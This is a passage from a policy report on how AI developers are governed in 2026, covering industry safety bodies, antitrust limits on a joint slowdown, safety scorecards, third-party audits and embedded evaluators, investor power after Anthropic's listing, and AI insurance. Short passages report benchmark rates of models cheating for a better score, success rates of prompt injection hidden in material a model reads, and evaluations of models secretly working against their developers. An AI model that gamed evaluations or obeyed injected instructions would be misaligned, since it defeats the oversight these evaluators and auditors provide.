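Amodei calls his wider strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He explains one way it works in his November essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. The only evidence for this is his own account, and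 recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. thezvi also objects that Anthropic can set this example only by racing to build superintelligence itself, which pushes its rivals to race too.

The companies were already talking before the essay came out, though it may have sped up the talks. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that the three companies were working on a standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July.

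Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a safety organization provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* says it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out what the companies' voluntary commitments require in practice. It appears not to have launched by early December.

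Some important competitors, including Meta and many developers of open models, are not expected to be in the plan's first round of assessments. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination and said each company should be responsible for its own products. SAFA could therefore increase the three companies' trust in one another without telling them anything about Meta.

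The White House accord of September brought in a wider group, with Meta and Nvidia signing alongside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the shared deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Common deadlines let each company see whether the others have kept up. However, the accord is voluntary, and the deadlines concern controls inside each company rather than the speed of development.

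### From promises to a law

By November Amodei no longer thought voluntary action was enough. On the 30th he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he asked Congress to bind every developer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists his main proposals:

- risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release
- mandatory testing by the government or licensed auditors
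- evaluators embedded in each company
- limits on AI systems improving themselves
- power for a regulator to block models that are too dangerous

He also wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a weaker version on its own, promising to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on making AI more capable. It also delayed training its next model.

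Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours but did not match these proposals. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company would have to prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next. UA.News points out that they did not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI proposed measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that labs calculate this differently. Without a common measure, companies could disagree about whether one of them had crossed a limit.

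### Do these calls protect the companies making them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning big companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He argued, in an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large lab can absorb but a small company with many custom models can't. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the companies' requests sounded like "moat digging". Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down.

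Sacks is right about fixed costs, but how much they matter depends on where the threshold is. A federal law could spare smaller developers the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does. Amodei would leave the capability thresholds to a regulator, so it's unclear how many small companies his plan would cover. Supporters of wider rules reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

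Parts of the November plan would hurt Anthropic. The waiting period would bind whichever company had the most powerful new model, giving the others time to catch up. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules, and said obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. He may have taken the position on state rules partly under pressure, though. The federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including the part on state laws.

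Amodei's motives matter less than the text of any law. He could sincerely fear the technology and still propose rules that suit Anthropic, since its staff know best which rules it can accept. Legislators could reduce that risk by exempting small developers from costly duties and not letting the industry choose its auditors.

### What antitrust law forbids

Rival AI developers that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. A company that breaks the law can face criminal fines, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow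 innovation. A law on joint research gives only partial protection.

A safety purpose may not protect an agreement between rival developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by an association of engineers. The association had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

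A company can slow down on its own, and competitors can jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them. They can also share technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but says it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

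This explains why Lehane could say that OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google. He compared the companies to airlines working together on safety. According to Asianet Newsable, the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow or halt development. Amodei, who wanted coordination on the pace of development, asked for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

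Officials from both parties were sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. In the Washington Monthly, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue, which would be a simple way to find out how much cooperation the law already allows.

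Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much smaller exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, but it would not cover a joint slowdown. In mid-September Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not finished that bill at the end of November, so the exemption was not law.

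### How two older industries policed themselves

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators inspects each plant. INPO grades the plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also uses the grades when setting premiums.

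INPO keeps its grades from the public, which encourages plant staff to be frank. Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner resisted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. American plants became much more reliable in the decades after 1979, but the regulator was also tightening its rules, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

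The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, was weaker. The US trade association adopted it in 1988, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands. Members had to commit to codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years they faced no outside audits and no explicit penalty for falling short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

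The programme may have done more to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that members' plants had substantially fewer accidents. One possible reason is that a large explosion damages the reputation of every chemical company, while routine pollution mostly harms the people living nearby. AI developers may likewise find it easier to cooperate on preventing another Hugging Face attack than on problems that embarrass only one of them.

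Rival AI developers would find cooperation harder than nuclear plant operators did in the 1980s. Most electric utilities then had local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by showing a neighbour how it ran its plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and guard their model designs closely. The nuclear operators also had a regulator that could close a plant, and no American agency has comparable power over an AI model.

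The three AI companies reportedly modelled SAFA on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine or expel brokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA. The reported plan for SAFA includes no government supervisor and no penalty for members that ignore its standards, so it looks more like the early Responsible Care than like FINRA.

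## What can watchdogs, outside evaluators, investors and insurers add?

Watchdogs, evaluators, investors and insurers have no legal authority over a developer. To change the developer's behavior, they usually need help from someone with more power, such as a regulator, a large customer or the developer's own board. For example, The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could have forced OpenAI to act only if California's attorney general had taken it up.

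### How the AI Safety Index works

Some watchdog groups grade developers and publish the results. One widely reported example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute publishes the index about twice a year and says it is meant to pressure companies through their reputations.

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from published documents, research papers, news reports and test results. It also sent the companies a survey where they could describe practices they had not made public. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see where the experts disagreed.

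The last column of the table covers "existential safety", meaning whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable AI.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
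| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If a single reviewer had scored OpenAI 0.14 higher, its grade would not have fallen.

The index reaches people with more power mainly through the press. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause development. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the grades as a question about suppliers, as a corporate buyer might.

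### Do scorecards grade documents or safety?

A company can raise its grade by publishing better documents without making any model safer. eWeek warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute itself lists ways for companies to score better "with relatively modest effort", and for several companies the first item is publishing a full safety framework. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models explicitly grades disclosure. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for instance, a company earns a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. This is a fair measure of transparency, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a measure of safety.

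The AI Safety Index takes some conduct and test results into account. For example, its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The Hugging Face attack is a useful check on the index's grades because it happened in the month the index came out. OpenAI had just ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. The grade reflected how much OpenAI tested, but gave readers little information about how safely it ran the tests. The reviewers had also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company. This advice came close to identifying the real weakness, but someone who read only the letter grades would have missed it.

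The graders also have their own views on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and two of the seven reviewers founded advocacy groups. These views may make them harsher on the whole industry, but they explain less about why one company scores above another. Mistral may be an exception, because its leaders play down extreme risks from AI and it came last in an index that treats those risks as central.

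Another way to grade developers is to test their models directly. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in late 2026 that combines 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the first results. In 25 scenarios that gave models a chance to cheat for a better score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading, Google did best. Attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

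A company's rank depends heavily on which behaviour the tester picks. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to the industry. It developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Tests like these also cannot show whether a developer stores its models securely or runs dangerous experiments carefully.

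### How much can an evaluator see?

An outside evaluator with the same access as a paying customer can find out how a released model behaves. Some evaluators also get models before release. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers, including METR and Apollo Research, early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. To judge the risks of a model that never leaves the company, an evaluator needs access to internal code, training data, monitoring records and staff.

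*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for making this deeper access routine. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check based on secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

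| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and look at risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
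| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No auditor can currently rule out deliberate deception by a developer. A clean report therefore means only that the auditor found no serious problem in what the developer showed it. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding can become misleading within days as a company changes its models, so auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change.

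Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would get more work if audits became routine. They also know from experience what developers refuse to show them.

### Who pays, and who may publish?

Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, who may go easy on a valuable client. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

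An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access, and the Hugging Face investigators drafted parts of their report with future invitations in mind.

Evaluators' right to publish matters just as much, because regulators and customers can use only the findings they can read. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to study its system for monitoring agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but they were escorted and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own what it had removed. Under such terms, a regulator reading the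 summary can't tell whether something important is missing.

Developers have good reason for some of these limits, since an evaluator who works inside several companies could carry secrets from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the developer's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company could cite a narrow, friendly assessment in court or in a sales pitch as proof that it was careful.

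### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an independent expert who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that developers start hosting them now. At a minimum, the evaluators would assess how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate a serious finding.

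Altman promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI also intends to have it assess the company's monitoring.
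- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. California sued the company the same day, but four agreements take time to negotiate, so OpenAI must have started on them before the lawsuit.

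The access is more limited than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might well deter an employee with a complaint about management. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

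Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

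Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, on terms that show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. If an engineer tells the team that a monitoring tool was off for a week, for example, they can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also has the right to describe the restrictions on its work. METR and Redwood had weaker publication rights in the summer.

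The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks that the assessments are valuable and the assessors well chosen, but that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

He is right on both counts. The assessors will see training data, source code and unreleased models that outsiders could not examine before. But they would still need somewhere to take a warning that OpenAI ignored. SB 53 does not protect contractors, so an embedded assessor who went to California's attorney general would probably have no claim under it if OpenAI retaliated.

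### What Anthropic's listing changes for investors

Investors can refuse to fund a developer, sell their shares, vote on its directors, sue it over misleading statements, or file a resolution asking it to do something. Large shareholders often raise a concern privately first, and researchers have found that this sometimes changes what companies do. Until recently, most of these tools were of little use against OpenAI or Anthropic because only a small group of private investors held shares in either.

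Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), and was worth about $2 trillion when trading began.

The listing adds legal duties to disclose. A listed American company must publish regular reports that include its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important, a right that SB 53 does not give them. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing was about 94 pages long and included a warning that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Such warnings also protect the company, which can later argue that it told investors about the danger. They seldom include the company's estimate of how likely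 the danger is.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its stock market listing made it easier for shareholders to sue them for failing to do so, though this change drew less notice. Under Delaware law, shareholders bringing such a suit need 2% of the shares if the company is private, but $2 million worth is enough if it is listed. At Anthropic's opening value, 2% would have cost about $40 billion. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest.

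Anthropic's share structure leaves outside investors with much less power over votes:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters.
- A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to a company controlled by the seven co-founders.
- A Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake, choose a majority of the board.
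- Class N shares normally carry no vote. Amazon and Alphabet, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, hold about two-thirds of them.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that public shareholders, even voting together, could not win a general vote against the founders. The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Their control would end only if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days, and only after another 450 days had passed.

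A safety resolution could still embarrass Anthropic. In 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple backed a union federation's request for a report on its use of AI, a large share for a proposal that management opposed. But under the federal rule as it stood in 2025, a shareholder needed to have held $25,000 of shares for a year before filing a resolution, or a smaller amount for longer. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading would probably have to wait for the 2028 annual meeting. Founders also control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so other shareholders cannot pass a resolution there without the founders' support.

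These limits can protect safety as well as weaken it. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that Anthropic is unprofitable, has taken on $6.2 billion in debt and needs much more money for computing. Many shareholders will want faster growth, and the founders and trustees can refuse them. They can also refuse investors who want more caution, so those investors have to persuade the founders or the trustees.

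The share price affects the founders whether or not anyone votes. Each held shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so a 10% fall after a serious incident would cost each about $2 billion. But the price could also rise if the company released a powerful model early and nothing went wrong.

### When does insurance make a company safer?

Insurance can make a company more careless because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, require precautions as a condition of cover, refuse claims after gross negligence, or pay for safety research.

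On this account, insurers can improve safety most where a company would otherwise take too little care. One common reason a company does so is that it can't lose more than it owns. As an invented example, suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion accident, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
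| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to everyone | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer's expected loss, uninsured | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Premium for full cover, priced at the expected harm | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

An uninsured developer won't pay $2 billion for a precaution that saves society $5 billion if its own gain is only $500 million. Requiring it to buy full insurance would give it a good reason to take the precaution, because its premium would fall by $5 billion. It would never buy this insurance voluntarily, since it would be paying $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. If the insurer can't check whether the precaution is in place, it can't offer the discount, and the insurance only adds moral hazard.

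Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders rather than the product's users. Customers already punish a company whose product hurts them, but they may not notice a danger to strangers. He finds other reasons for AI companies to take too little care, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that one company pays for but all of them benefit from.

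AI risk is harder for insurers to price and cover. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and the technology changes faster than they can gather more. A single faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, whereas insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. The trillion-dollar accident in the example would use up roughly all the capital that American property and liability insurers held in 2024. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident, according to International Business Times.

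Trout therefore doubts that the market will solve the problem on its own. He proposes a law requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to insist on inspections. The law would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer. He thinks a broad requirement that any cheap policy could satisfy would be worse. Insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or settled for box-ticking. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper.

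An insurer jointly owned by AI developers would resemble nuclear operators' insurance arrangements, but each developer would have to let a company partly owned by its rivals inspect its most secret work.

### What insurers have excluded

In practice, insurers have mostly reduced their exposure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. One of WR Berkley's exclusions applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude coverage for harm caused by generative AI from general business policies starting in January 2026.

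These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A blanket exclusion does little for safety, because a business loses its cover whether it buys from a careful developer or a careless one. It might help indirectly if uninsured businesses start asking developers to accept liability in their contracts. A policy that covered only models with an outside audit would press developers more directly. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require the developers they buy from to have explicit AI cover.

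Developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to pay large claims. If a developer pays its own claims, no insurer will ask to inspect its safeguards.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit groups

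Critics of a developer can face legal costs. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas that year to at least seven non-profit groups, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. A party to a civil case can use a subpoena to demand documents from people who are not involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI sent these as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company.

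Encode's Nathan Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner with his wife. He said OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a record of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

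Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon said the group had not fully disclosed its funding. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk was behind their work.

OpenAI had a reasonable basis for asking Encode about Musk's money, since Encode had joined the argument in court. It also had some basis for asking the Future of Life Institute, which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. But asking about funding does not require a list of the journalists someone has spoken to, and messages about a state safety bill have little obvious bearing on OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

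Even if a subpoena produces no documents, a small group has to spend time and money responding to it, a burden OpenAI can bear far more easily. Johnston said the episode also made it harder for the Midas Project to buy insurance. Former employees and officials may be less willing to talk to a watchdog if they think a developer could later demand their messages, and without sources the watchdog would have little to pass on to regulators.

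## When does quiet engagement get results?

An outside party can also simply ask, and a developer may concede more in private than it would in public.

Executives can give way in private without losing face. When a regulator publicly demands a change, agreeing to it can look like an admission of fault, which competitors and opposing lawyers can use against the company. If the company agrees in private, it can later announce the change as its own idea, or never announce it.

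In a confidential conversation, a developer can explain things it would not publish, such as how a safety filter works or why a test failed. The outsider may learn that the danger is smaller than it looked, or that a different fix would work better. Publicizing a security flaw can also do direct harm, because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. A tester who reports the jailbreak privately gives the company a chance to block it before attackers learn of it.

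The same secrecy makes a promise hard to check. Only the outsider could notice if the company broke it, and the outsider often has to take the company's word. An outsider can also come to value access more than the change they wanted. An official who has regular calls with a chief executive, for example, could lose them by pressing too hard.

A developer usually loses nothing by delaying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a change would cost a company $10 million and a public fight over it would cost $50 million. The company can expect to save money by agreeing only if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 20%. It can ignore an outsider who has no option beyond quiet requests, and it can stall one who has other options to see whether the threat is real. But the company may act without any threat if it wants the change too, as it usually does when the change would fix a security flaw.

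### How often companies agree to private requests from shareholders

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI developers agree to private requests. The best figures come from investors in other industries. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) analysed the records of a large asset manager that pressed 613 listed American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The records contain 2,152 "sequences", each a series of contacts pressing a company for a change.

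The company made the change in 18% of the sequences, according to Karakaş (2015), who summarises the study under the same title. The median success took a year and the average nearly a year and a half. Requests about how a company governs itself did better than requests about its effects on other people:

| | Environmental and social | Corporate governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences | 1,252 | 900 |
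| Success rate | 13% | 24% |
| Average contacts per sequence | 3.7 | 2.2 |

AI safety requests are probably more like environmental and social requests, because the company pays for the change and much of the benefit goes to outsiders.

Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change, or if they had agreed to an earlier request from the same investor. The asset manager also succeeded more often when it worked with other investors or interested groups, and this helped most on environmental and social issues.

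Some of the companies might have made the change without being asked, so the 18% figure does not measure the effect of asking. The asset manager also held shares that it could vote or sell, which gave it leverage that most people who write to OpenAI lack. Companies that agreed outperformed others of similar size on the stock market by 7.1% over the year after the first contact, so many of the requests may have been good for business. Delaying a model in the middle of a race probably isn't good for business, so a request to do that may have less than a 13% chance of success.

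A typical wait of a year is also long for AI. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT‑5.6 Sol between February and July 2026, so a developer might already be selling its next model by the time it agreed to a safeguard for the previous one.

### The OpenAI restructuring agreement

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI the most detailed safety terms that any outsider is known to have obtained from an AI developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business without the non-profit, which would do charitable work in areas such as health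 care and education.

The two attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. If either had objected, OpenAI could have faced a long court fight. Delay would have been costly because OpenAI needed the new structure to raise money, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of a planned investment conditional on it.

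Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its first plan and said the non-profit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The two offices spent several more months on the details.

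OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed their agreement on 27 October 2025. Its main safety terms are:

- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
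- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business. Within a year, at least one more director must also sit only on the non-profit's board.
- The business must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the non-profit's directors twice a year.
- The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to certain changes in the company's mission or its own voting rights.

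The agreement avoids some of the usual weaknesses of a private promise because anyone can read it, a San Francisco court settles disputes over it, and neither side can end it alone.

Whether this was a good result depends on what you compare it with. The table draws on the comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

| | Before (2019–2025) | First plan (December 2024) | Final terms (October 2025) |
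| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
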